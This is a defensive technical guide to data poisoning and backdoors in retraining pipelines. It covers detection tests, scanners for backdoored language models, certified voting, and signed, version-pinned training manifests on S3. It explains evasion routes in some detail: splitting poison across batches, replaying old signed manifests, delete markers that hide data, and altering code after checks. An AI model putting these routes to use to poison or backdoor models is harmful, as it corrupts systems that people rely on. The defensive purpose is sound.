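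One test used a filter made of three models, each trained on different features of a separate set of files. The pipeline accepted a new file only if all three models agreed on it. The filter removed 95.6% of the poison and kept 84.5% of the clean data. At that rate, a company that received 100,000 clean files a day would have to discard 15,500 of them or review them by hand.

The 95.6% figure applies to the most heavily modified files, which did little damage, while the most damaging files had only two import additions. Dolejš and colleagues describe import changes as highly detectable too, but the 95.6% figure doesn't measure how many of those files the filter would stop. The experiment also used only 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, so it can't show what happens when an attacker keeps feeding files to a detector that retrains weekly.

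### Tests designed to find poisoning

Researchers have proposed many specialised tests. Cinà and colleagues counted more than 70 defences in computer vision alone. The table compares what the main types need.

| Test | What it needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out test | Trusted test data | One more training run for each batch tested |
| Conformal separability test | Training data known to be clean | A second model trained on the clean data |
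| Spectral signatures or activation clustering | A trained neural network and all its training data | Processing every training row, then retraining without suspicious ones |
| Pattern reconstruction | The finished model, and for some methods its weights | A search over possible patterns |
| Partitioned voting | Control over how training works | Training many models and running all of them for every prediction |

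### Leaving out a batch

A leave-out test trains one model with a new batch of data and another without it, then compares them on trusted test data. The company rejects the batch if it makes the model worse. The method works with any type of model and requires no assumptions about what poisoned data looks like. But it uses the same kind of score as the promotion gate, so an attack that causes only four more errors on the holdout set will pass this test too.

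It can also miss poison that arrives in more than one batch. Suppose an attacker splits the 160 false rows between two batches of 80. With both batches, the tree's fraud estimate for the region is 0.18, as before. Leaving out either one raises the estimate to 36/120, or 0.30, still below the 0.50 needed to block a payment. The decisions don't change, so both batches look harmless. The company could leave out pairs of batches instead, but testing every pair of 30 batches takes 435 training runs.

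### A proposal for provable detection

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) also compares two models, one trained on data known to be clean and the other on the suspect data. Its Conformal Separability Test checks whether the two models share any plausible label for a given input.

For each possible label, each model gets a p-value. This is roughly the share of reference examples that look at least as unusual as the input would with that label, so a low value means that the label is implausible. The test then computes:

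$$
p_\cap(x) = \max_{y}\, \min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x, y),\; p_{\text{suspect}}(x, y)\big)
$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* ranges over the possible labels. Suppose the clean model gives "fraud" a p-value of 0.80 and "legitimate" 0.03 for some payment, while the suspect model gives them 0.02 and 0.90. The smaller p-value is 0.02 for "fraud" and 0.03 for "legitimate", and the larger of these two is 0.03. If the threshold is 0.05, 0.03 falls below it, so no label is plausible under both models and the test flags the payment.

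If the two datasets are independent and the order of rows within each carries no information, the chance of such a result is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², where ε is the threshold, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. The detection guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack, roughly, as one where the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and is the only plausible label under the poisoned one. Any input that meets this definition fails the test more or less automatically. The proof does not cover other attacks.

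In experiments on CIFAR-10, the test missed 1% to 3% of images with the activation pattern at poison rates between 0.1% and 1%. It wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of clean images. At a poison rate of 0.002%, it missed nearly half of the images with the pattern, and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time.

These poison rates are hard to apply to a stored file. The researchers chose new random images to poison on every pass through the data, and they made 200 passes for CIFAR-10. A rate of 0.002% is one image in 50,000, but over 200 passes the model could have been trained on up to 200 different poisoned images, which an attacker who edits a file once can't achieve.

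The test also did fairly well against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

For a retraining pipeline, the most serious gap is that the formal definition leaves out attacks that only add rows. Esfandiari and colleagues argue that sudden growth would look suspicious in a dataset such as Wikipedia's, but a continuous-training file grows all the time, so growth would hardly stand out. Legitimate drift is also a problem. If a new kind of fraud appears, a model trained on last year's clean data may disagree with a new model for good reasons, and the company can't determine from the test which model is right.

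### Looking for poison inside a neural network

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, as it computes its answer. Two methods from 2018 use these numbers to look for poisoned training rows. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), one of these, the spectral method, starts by training a model on the suspect data, so the company has to build the possibly poisoned model before it can test the rows.

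The method, called **spectral signatures**, takes all the rows with one label, subtracts their average activations and finds the direction in which the remaining values vary most. Each row's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$
s_i = \big((a_i - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2
$$

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the row's activations, *ā* is the average for its label, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this can work because rows with the same activation pattern resemble one another inside the network more than they resemble clean rows with the same label, so together they can create a dominant direction of variation. The company removes the highest-scoring rows and retrains the model.

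**Activation clustering** splits the rows with each label into two groups by their activations and treats the smaller group as suspicious. It always produces two groups, even from clean data, so it needs a rule for when to ignore them.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. The BadNets-style attack put a white square in the corner of each poisoned image. Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller group in a class only if it makes up at most 35% of that class. In the table, a ROC AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

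| Images and poison rate | Attack success rate | Spectral signatures, ROC AUC | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays, 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

In the last row, the attack worked almost every time and both detectors failed. Clustering probably missed the poisoned images because of the 35% rule. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the attacker relabelled another 5,000 as the target class, so half of that class was poisoned and neither group was small enough to flag. Tamang considers this explanation plausible but unconfirmed, and cannot explain why spectral signatures failed.

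Clustering also raised false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none. The runs differed only in the random starting point of training. The study is by a single author and uses one simple attack, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

The fraud classifier has the opposite problem from CIFAR-10's crowded class. If an attacker adds 160 rows labelled "legitimate", they make up only 0.016% of that class. The smallest share in Tamang's experiments was about 3.7%, more than 200 times as large. A false-alarm rate of 3% would flag 30,000 rows in the payments file, and someone would have to find the 160 among them, if the detector had flagged them at all. If the classifier is a set of decision trees, it has no layers of activations to examine, so the company would need a different method.

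### Reconstructing the activation pattern

Another approach tests the finished model instead of the training data. It searches for a small change that produces the same output when added to almost any input. If it finds one, the model may have a backdoor.

In a table of payments, a fairly complete search is possible when the pattern is small. Suppose the fraud classifier has 20 fields with ten possible values each. Three values can be combined in 1.14 million ways, and testing each combination on 1,000 known frauds would take 1.14 billion predictions, which is feasible for a small model. Testing combinations of four values would take about 48 billion. Judging the results is harder, because some combinations, such as a small repeat purchase at a familiar shop, should lower the fraud score, and an attacker could choose a pattern that looks equally innocent.

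Language models can't be searched exhaustively, because there are far too many possible phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make a backdoored model repeat parts of its poisoned training data, including the activation pattern.
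2. It picks out suspicious fragments from this text.
3. It scores each fragment by its effects on the model. An activation pattern tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

The scanner runs the model without training it further, and its operator doesn't need to know the pattern or what the backdoor does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms in about one of every 18 such tests.

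Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that a customer can use only through a provider's interface. It also says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

It is also unclear how often models repeat their poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried Microsoft's method on a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Their own detector doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but probably not the backdoor, because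 the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models differ.

The output is a ranked list of prompt groups for a person to read. In tests on 518 groups, the relevant ones ranked much higher than they would in a random order, including for backdoors that other researchers had built. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the activation patterns, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A company with a narrower collection might see nothing unusual. Training a new copy for every model version would also add a fair amount of work to a daily pipeline.

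A reconstructed pattern may not be the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than those used in the poisoning could also set off a backdoor, and Microsoft found that parts of the original phrase often work. Detection is easier because a near match is enough, but investigators who search old logs for the reconstructed phrase may miss the attacker's requests.

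BAIT, a scanner described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), reconstructs the response that the attacker wants and treats a model as backdoored if its score exceeds 0.9. Its developers also tried it on closed OpenAI models, whose weights they could not inspect. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks each prompt as it arrives and rejects those that cause unusual activity in a model's adapter, a small set of weights added during fine-tuning. Checking prompts as they arrive has an advantage over any test before release, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to present the real pattern that activates it.

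### Voting among separately trained models

The tests described so far are meant to detect poisoned data. A certified defence guarantees that a certain number of altered rows can't change a particular prediction, even if nobody detects them.

The usual method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains that this works only if changing one record doesn't affect which part any other record goes into. A hash of each record's contents can determine its part, so an added record affects only one model. An edited record can affect two, because the edit may move it to a different part.

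Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, give the standard guarantee for changed labels. For a model with two possible answers, it comes to:

$$
\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor
$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the winning and losing answers, *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the losing answer and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. If 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a payment is fraud and ties count as legitimate, the company can be certain that 29 changed labels would not reverse the decision, but a thirtieth could reverse it by producing a tie.

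That looks like just enough to defeat the earlier attack, which relabelled 29 frauds, but the models would probably never vote 80 to 20 on those payments. The region has only 40 clean rows, so if the company divides them among 100 models, about two-thirds of the models will be trained on none of them. Those models may well vote "legitimate" even without an attack. The guarantee would then apply to a wrong answer, because it ensures only that the vote won't change.

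Splitting the training data into fewer parts gives each model more data but weakens the guarantee. Ten models that all agree can tolerate at most four or five changed labels. Tolerating 160 added rows could take 321 models that all agree, each trained on about 3,100 rows. That may be enough data for common kinds of payment, but rare ones need more data per model and are the easiest to poison. Someone who can overwrite the whole file can change thousands of rows, far more than any of these guarantees covers.

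The standard guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one false label can reverse a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then combine the results. On CIFAR-10, their method with the training data split into ten parts tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median image than the standard calculation did with 1,000 parts. Using fewer parts could save a lot of computing, but their main results are for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks and cover only changed labels.

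Voting may also work better in practice than the guarantees imply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack meant to make a small language model insert a chosen topic or brand into its answers. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack for one topic succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. The paper used an existing attack, and an attacker who knew about the voting might design a better one.

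### Testing the checks with planted poison

A company unsure which of these defences suits its pipeline can start by measuring how easily the pipeline learns a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed this in *Mithridates*, partly because the defences available at the time took so much extra work. One made training three to twelve times slower, and another required 1,000 models.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov poison a copy of the training data with a large, obvious pattern and increase the amount of poison until the model learns the pattern. A realistic backdoor has a subtler pattern and should need more poison, so the result is a cautious estimate of what the pipeline can withstand. They made models three to five times as resistant by adjusting ordinary training settings, with only a small loss of accuracy. Their measure is a percentage of the training data, which can mislead as the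 dataset grows. A company should therefore repeat the measurement periodically and also record the number of poisoned rows.

The payments company could test its alarms the same way. In an isolated copy of the pipeline, it could plant 160 false rows in one region and see whether any check flags them, then repeat the test with 1,600 and 16,000. It should also plant a backdoor and test the finished model on payments that contain the pattern, to confirm that the model learned it. If the checks flag nothing below 16,000 rows and the backdoor works with 160, better access controls will probably help more than a tighter promotion gate.

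## How to verify that training reads the approved data

Access controls make the training file harder to change, but they can't establish that a particular run read the approved file. To verify that, the company has to record the approved file's hash and make the training job stop if the file it reads has a different one. Unlike the statistical checks, this one detects any change to the file. The earlier attack changed 29 labels in a million rows, too few to stand out from the normal variation between files, but changing even one label changes the hash.

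### What each safeguard proves

Storage services and pipeline tools offer several safeguards that are easy to confuse.

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one from which someone computed the hash | Who computed it, and whether the contents were honest |
| Digital signature | Someone able to use a certain private key signed exactly these contents | When they signed, and whether they should have |
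| Version identifier | Which of several stored copies to read | Whether anyone approved that copy |
| Write-once lock | Nobody can overwrite or delete one stored version before a set date | Whether the training job reads that version |
| Lineage record | What the pipeline reported about the data, code and earlier model | Whether the report is true |

Checking the training file against a hash helps only if the attacker can't change the stored hash. If the training file and its hash are in the same bucket, anyone who can replace one can probably replace the other.

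A signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. According to AWS's *Sign*, the owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that it hasn't changed since. The company can keep the signed list in ordinary storage, as long as an attacker can't use the private key or replace the public key.

### Encryption with a managed key is not a signature

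After Brainjacked, Mitiga advised companies to "digitally sign datasets (SHA-256 + KMS envelope encryption)", where KMS is Amazon's key-management service. Signing datasets is good advice, but the method in brackets doesn't produce a signature because neither part uses a private signing key. SHA-256 is a hash function, and envelope encryption encrypts a file with one key and then encrypts that key with a second one.

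Encryption keeps people without the key from reading a file, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the contents. According to AWS, S3 encrypts a file with a KMS key for any writer who has permission to generate a data key, and since January 2023 it has encrypted every new upload by default, even without a KMS key. S3 therefore encrypts a poisoned upload the same way as a clean one and decrypts both for the training job.

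S3 encryption supports only symmetric keys, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, so it can't use the key pair that a KMS signature needs, which is created for signing.

Encryption can still help control who writes the data. If the bucket accepts only files encrypted with one particular key, and only the approval program may generate data keys from it, S3 will refuse a write from the receipt-upload form. This protection depends on the permission on the key, so it disappears if someone grants that permission too widely.

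### A locked file can still be replaced

S3's write-once lock, Object Lock, protects a stored version of a file but doesn't prevent new versions from being added (AWS, *Locking objects with Object Lock*). If someone uploads a file under the name of a locked one, S3 accepts it as a new version and leaves the old one intact.

A training job that requests the approved file only by name can get the wrong version. According to AWS's *Retrieving object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, a simple request returns the current version, and retrieving an older one requires its version ID. Suppose the payments company locks its approved file on Monday and an attacker uploads an altered copy under the same name on Tuesday. The lock keeps the approved version intact, but a job that requests the file by name on Wednesday trains on the altered copy.

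People do misunderstand how S3 Object Lock handles overwrites. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *[rgw] Objects with S3 Object Lock (WORM) getting overwritten*, a user of Ceph, a storage system that imitates S3, reported being able to overwrite locked files by uploading others with the same names, which is how Amazon designed the feature to work.

Deleting a file has a similar effect. If someone deletes a locked file without naming a version, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. The locked data remains, but a job that reads every current file under a path would silently skip it. An attacker could use this to exclude a batch containing most examples of one kind of fraud from training.

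Amazon S3's Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, people with a special permission can remove the lock, and Amazon's web console includes the necessary override in its requests by default. In compliance mode, not even the account's root user can delete a locked version early without deleting the whole account. Operators can also set S3 to lock every new file in a bucket automatically, but then it locks any version an attacker uploads too. This preserves evidence, although in compliance mode the company can't delete the poisoned file until the lock expires.

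Locks help with recovery because they preserve the approved copy. The company also has to specify which version the training job reads to control what the next model learns from.

### The full procedure

The procedure below uses a signed manifest of versions and hashes, unlike SageMaker's own manifest, which lists only file names.

1. **Quarantine the raw files.** Every source writes to a bucket that the training job can't read. A new file there starts the checks but not training.
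2. **Freeze a snapshot.** A separate program copies the exact raw version to a protected bucket under a new name, then records the copy's version ID and hash. It should stop if the storage event gives no version ID, which AWS says happens when the bucket doesn't keep versions.
3. **Validate the snapshot.** The checks read the frozen copy, so nobody can change the raw file between the check and training.
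4. **Approve it.** A reviewer looks at the results and at what has changed since the last approved dataset. For routine batches, a program with its own identity can do this.
5. **Write and sign the manifest.** The approver's identity is the only one that can use the signing key.
6. **Start training from the manifest.** The company removes any storage trigger that starts training from a raw upload. A small launcher program checks the signature and starts the run.
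7. **Verify inside the job.** Before reading any rows, the job checks the signature again, fetches the listed versions, computes their hashes and compares them with the manifest.
8. **Record the manifest's hash with the model.** The registry entry also holds the model file's hash, and the training service signs both together.
9. **Verify before deployment.** The deployment workflow checks both signatures and the model file's hash, and confirms that nobody has withdrawn approval of the dataset.

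The data check in step 7 passes only if both of these conditions hold:

$$
\text{Verify}\big(k,\, H(M),\, \sigma\big) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(F_i) = h_i \ \text{ for every listed file } i
$$

Here *M* is the manifest, σ is its signature, *k* is the approver's public key and *H* is the hash function. *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is a file the job has fetched, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash listed for it in the manifest. A single signature can cover any number of files because it covers the manifest, which contains the hash of each file. Signing the manifest's hash also avoids the KMS message limit of 4,096 bytes, which a long manifest would exceed.

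Permissions can help enforce the version numbers. According to AWS's *GetObject*, reading a specific version requires a different permission from reading the current version. If the job's role has only the permission for specific versions, a request that omits the version ID because of a programming mistake will fail instead of fetching the newest version.

SageMaker's standard S3 input has no field for a version ID, so either the job's own code must fetch the approved versions or the launcher must copy them to a location reserved for that run. The job should then train from the same local copy that it hashed, because the check doesn't cover data downloaded afterward.

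When training runs on several machines, an operator can divide the files so that each machine gets only a share of them, according to AWS. Each machine can check its own files, but the launcher must also confirm that the machines together received every file in the manifest.

### A manifest for the fraud classifier

A manifest for the payments company might look like this, with the long identifiers shortened:

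```json
{
  "dataset": "fraud-classifier",
  "sequence": 212,
  "approved_at": "2026-10-05T09:40Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-12T09:40Z",
  "files": [
    {
      "name": "approved-data/payments-212.csv",
      "version": "kT4x...9aQ",
      "sha256": "7be1...40c9",
      "rows": 1000000
    },
    {
      "name": "holdout-data/holdout-3.csv",
      "version": "Zp8d...r2M",
      "sha256": "e52d...91fa",
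      "rows": 100000
    }
  ],
  "training_code_sha256": "18ac...7d03"
}
```

The manifest includes the holdout set because an attacker could relabel the test rows too. It includes the training code because changed code could skip the check.

The sequence number and expiry date protect against the reuse of an old manifest with a valid signature. An attacker could present last spring's manifest so that the company retrains on data from before a new kind of fraud appeared. Every hash and signature would be correct. AWS warns that signatures contain no timestamp and recommends limiting how long each one is valid. The launcher should reject a manifest that has expired or has a lower sequence number than the last one. If the company wants to go back to older data, it can approve that data again under a new number.

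### What happens to one altered row

Suppose row 618,204 records a theft from last year, and an attacker changes its label from "fraud" to "legitimate". The effect depends on where they make the change.

If an attacker uploads the altered file to the approved bucket under the existing name, S3 stores it as a new version. The training job still requests the version listed in the manifest, so it trains on the correct label. Nothing fails, so the company might not notice the attempt. It should set an alert for any second write to an approved name, because the snapshot program writes each name only once.

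If the attacker alters the copy that the launcher made for this run, the job computes a hash that differs from the one in the manifest and stops at step 7. The company can't tell from the hash which row changed, but it can find out by comparing the copy with the locked original.

A more careful attacker might also edit the manifest to list the altered file's version and hash. The hashes would then match, but the launcher would reject the manifest at step 6 because the signature belongs to the original text. KMS raises an error when a signature is wrong, as AWS's *Verify* describes. The launcher has to stop on every error, including one caused by an outage. Engineers often write scripts that log an error and continue, which would let the altered row through.

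Finally, the attacker could change the row in quarantine, before the snapshot. The program then hashes the altered file, and every later hash and signature check passes. Only steps 3 and 4 can reject the row. A comparison with the last approved file would list a changed label on a year-old payment, and a reviewer could ask why it changed.

### Where the procedure fails

Poisoned data that arrives before approval gets a valid signature if the reviewer misses it. Examples include false dispute records, dishonest labels and payments that a fraudster makes as a customer. The signature may also do some harm, because staff may take "signed" to mean "safe" and check the data less carefully afterwards.

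The attacker must also be unable to use the signing key. If the receipt-upload form runs under a role that can write files and use the key, an attacker who takes over the form can sign an altered dataset. So can an attacker who takes over an administrator's account that can grant itself permission to sign. The company should allow only the approver's identity to sign and, if possible, keep the key in a separate account. It should also compare the signature log with its list of approvals, because a signature without an approval is strong evidence of misuse.

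Someone who can edit the training code can delete the check from step 7, or keep it and flip labels in memory after it passes, so every stored file and hash is still correct. The launcher should therefore confirm that the training code matches the hash in the manifest, and a second developer should review changes to the code. The launcher needs the same protection, but it is small and rarely changes, so it is fairly easy to review.

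The training service's signature in step 8 has a similar weakness. If the training job can use the signing key directly, altered code in the job can sign a false lineage record. The launcher or another service outside the job should create the record from the manifest it supplied, then sign the record.

The job can check the manifest's signature through KMS or with a downloaded copy of the public key. A check through KMS leaves an entry in Amazon's logs, so the company can look for runs with no matching entry. A downloaded key keeps working if KMS is unavailable, but the company has to make sure nobody replaces it.

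### The cost for frequent and streaming updates

Hashing the fraud classifier's training file takes very little computing time. At 500 bytes a row, the file is 500 MB, and a processor core that hashes 500 MB a second would finish in one second. A 50 TB dataset would take the same core about 28 hours, or 100 such cores about 17 minutes.

Keeping a full snapshot of a large dataset for every daily run can quickly increase storage costs. The company can avoid this by saving each day's new payments as a separate file and listing the old and new files in the manifest. It can record corrections to old labels in another file, with each payment's identifier, old label and new label. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre helped write, similarly recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry with a record of what changed. Keeping corrections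 separate also makes them easier to review, because reviewers don't have to find them among a million unchanged rows.

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, and a long lock in compliance mode would prevent the company from deleting old files that contain it. A short lock, or a governance-mode lock that very few people can override, is probably better for customer data.

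Streaming data is harder to snapshot because it has no natural end. The company can cut the stream into batches, but five-minute batches would produce 288 a day, far too many for a person to review. A program could check and sign each batch, and a person could approve one daily manifest that covers all 288. New payments would then wait up to a day, plus review time, before being used for training.

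If even a day is too long to wait, a program can do all the approving. The signature then shows only that the data passed automatic checks, so it adds no protection against poison designed to pass them. Automatic signing is still worth having because it would have blocked the Brainjacked attack. As Mitiga describes it, the attacker replaced the training file without going through any approval step, so the new file would have had no valid signature as long as the portal's role couldn't use the signing key.

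A system that updates its live model after every record can't use this procedure unchanged. It can sign batches of its input log after the updates, which helps investigators but doesn't keep a bad record out of the model. Holding records briefly and updating in small, checked batches is safer.

### How official guidance compares

The joint guidance comes closest to the full procedure. NSA and its partners recommend hashes, a signature when data enters the system, and a signed, append-only log of changes. Each person who revises the data should sign their revision. Before a training run, the operator should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort training and audit the whole database.

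These recommendations cover steps 1 to 7 reasonably well, but they give less guidance on linking a signed dataset to a particular model and checking that link before deployment. Without that check, a company could protect its data carefully and still deploy a model trained on different data.

The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which a future quantum computer should be unable to forge. KMS offers one such method, ML-DSA. Quantum resistance is a low priority for a manifest that expires in a week, but it matters more for records the company might need as evidence in ten years.

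The guidance recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This can help against general degradation, but experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it does little against a backdoor.

Amazon's machine-learning lens, a set of recommended practices, is weaker on this point. AWS rates the risk of not protecting against poisoning as high. It recommends verifying where data came from, recording who changed what and when, keeping versions of data and models, and encrypting both. But AWS doesn't recommend a signed manifest or a hash check before training, so a company could follow all of its advice on poisoning and still run a training job that reads the latest version under a given name.

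The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has split its advice among several documents. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and mitigations. It helps a company decide which attacks to plan for, but it doesn't explain how to build a pipeline. NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the taxonomy as a related publication.

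The overlays are more relevant to a retraining pipeline because they will cover training and test data as well as model weights. In January, NIST (2026) published a discussion draft for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which should include the fraud classifier. NIST has since renamed the project "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" and still says it will develop the series. According to the National Law Review, NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile extends supply-chain checks to data provenance and integrity. A company that needs a procedure now would do better to start from the joint guidance and add the missing steps.

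### Signing and provenance standards

Existing standards cover parts of this procedure. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes the files that make up a model and signs the list of hashes. The same method works for a folder of training files, but the signature wouldn't show which training run had read them.

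SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds, comes closer to making that link. Its provenance record lists a build's inputs and can include their hashes. A company could treat a training run as a build and list the signed manifest as one of its inputs. SPDX 3.0, a 2024 format for software inventories, can also describe datasets, including how the data was collected. Such an inventory is useful for audits, but it doesn't make a training job check the data it reads.

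NSA also recommends content credentials, which attach signed information to a photo or other media file about its origin and edits. These could help a company that trains an image classifier on outside photos. They are less useful for a table of payments, where a signature from each bank on its daily dispute file would serve the same purpose. NSA notes that content credentials alone can't establish whether the content is true, and a bank's signature couldn't establish whether its dispute records are true either.

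### Write routes and controls

The table shows how these controls apply to the ways someone can change the training data. It assumes that the job requests exact versions and that only the approver can sign.

| Write route | Exact versions and locks | Signed manifest | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Preserve the approved copy and ignore later ones | Exposes altered files, unless the credentials can also sign | Alerts for unexpected writes |
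| An application's role | Same | Exposes altered files | No access from the application to approved storage |
| A broad default role | Same | Exposes altered files, unless the role can sign or change the launcher | A deny rule on storage and on the signing key |
| Data-team insider | Prevent quiet changes after approval | Doesn't help if the insider approves their own data | Approval by a second person |
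| Labelling contractor | No effect on new labels | Signs false labels along with true ones | A second opinion on a sample of labels |
| Upstream database or feed | Preserve earlier batches | Signs whatever passes the checks | Review of changes to old records |
| Website listed in a dataset | Preserve the copy that the company reviewed | Exposes content that changed after approval | Review of the first download |
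| Ordinary use | No effect | Signs whatever passes the checks | Limits on how much each account can contribute |
| Change to the training code | No effect on labels altered in memory | Exposes changed code if the launcher checks its hash | Code review by a second developer |

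## How long poisoning survives later retraining

If poisoned rows get past approval and stay in the training data, every later run learns from them again. Even after the rows are deleted or otherwise drop out of the data, their effect can remain in the model's weights, which a warm start passes on to the next model. Retraining from scratch discards those weights, but the new model still learns from any poisoned rows left in the data.

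### Retraining from scratch

When a company retrains from scratch, poisoning lasts as long as the poisoned rows stay in the training data, which depends on how the company keeps its data. If the payments company retrains every day and one day's batch contains poisoned rows, the poisoning persists in each new model until those rows leave the training data.

| How the company keeps its data | What happens to the poisoned batch | Models trained on it |
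|---|---|---|
| A master file that changes only when someone edits it | It stays until someone removes it | 365 a year |
| An append-only set that keeps every batch | It stays, but new rows may dilute it | 365 a year |
| A sliding window of the last 90 days | It drops out after 90 days | About 90 |

Retraining less often doesn't shorten the exposure. If the company used the 90-day window but retrained every 30 days, the batch would enter only three models. Each would be in service for 30 days, so customers would still be served by a poisoned model for about 90 days.

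In an append-only set, the attacker's aim determines whether dilution helps. In the earlier decision-tree example, 160 false rows lowered the fraud estimate from 0.90 to 0.18 in a region that contains 40 of every million payments. If nine in ten new payments there are still fraud, the estimate rises back above 0.50 once the region gains just over 160 new payments. That takes about four million new payments overall, or 400 days at 10,000 a day. New data may never weaken a backdoor with a rare activation pattern, because the backdoor's strength depends mainly on the number of poisoned rows, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

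A sliding window removes old poison even if nobody notices the attack. Shortening the window to 30 days would remove poison sooner, but it would also reduce the number of false rows an attacker needs. The data would then include only about 12 payments from that region, and 48 false rows would be enough to lower the estimate to 0.18.

The window should use the date the storage service received each batch. If the company selects rows by the payment date inside the file, anyone who can write the file can keep a false row in the window longer by giving it a later date.

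### When a poisoned model labels its own training data

A sliding window no longer limits the damage if the poisoned model helps to label new data. Suppose a small merchant receives one honest payment a day, and an attacker wants the company to block the merchant's customers. The 90-day window holds 90 of these payments, all labelled legitimate. The attacker adds 160 similar rows labelled "fraud", which raises the estimated probability of fraud from 0 to 160/250, or 0.64. The company then starts blocking the honest payments.

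A blocked payment never goes through, so the cardholder can't later confirm or dispute it. If the company labels it as fraud because the model blocked it, the next model trains on that label.

| Day | Attacker's rows | Honest rows from before the attack | Rows the model labelled "fraud" | Estimated probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 90 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 160 | 45 | 45 | 0.82 |
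| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 1.00 |

By day 90, the attacker's rows have left the training window, but the estimate is higher than it was at the start. The poisoning no longer has a fixed end date, and an investigator who searched the current file would find none of the attacker's rows.

The loop is weaker when a poisoned model accepts fraudulent payments, because cardholders report many of them and their reports don't depend on the model. For blocked payments, the company can leave out rows whose only label is the model's own decision. But after 90 days, the file would contain no payments to this merchant, and the model would have to judge them by what it had learned about similar payments. The company therefore also needs people to check a random sample of blocked payments and label them independently.

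### Backdoors inherited by student models

The experiments closest to this loop use knowledge distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) poisoned image classifiers and then used them to train students on clean images. The students were smaller networks that couldn't reuse the teachers' weights, so a backdoor could reach them only through the teachers' outputs.

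Four ordinary backdoors worked on 96% to 100% of test images in the teachers but on less than 1% in the students. The students learned from the teachers' responses to clean images, which didn't contain the artificial patterns that activate these backdoors. Backdoors activated by patterns that already occur in ordinary images had success rates of 95% to 99% in the students.

Which classes the images covered mattered more than where the images came from. These backdoors still passed to student models when the images came from a different photo collection or a computer graphics program. When Lee and colleagues used only 50 of the original 1,000 classes, the backdoors survived if those 50 included the class that the attacker wanted the model to choose, but the attack success rate was zero if they did not.

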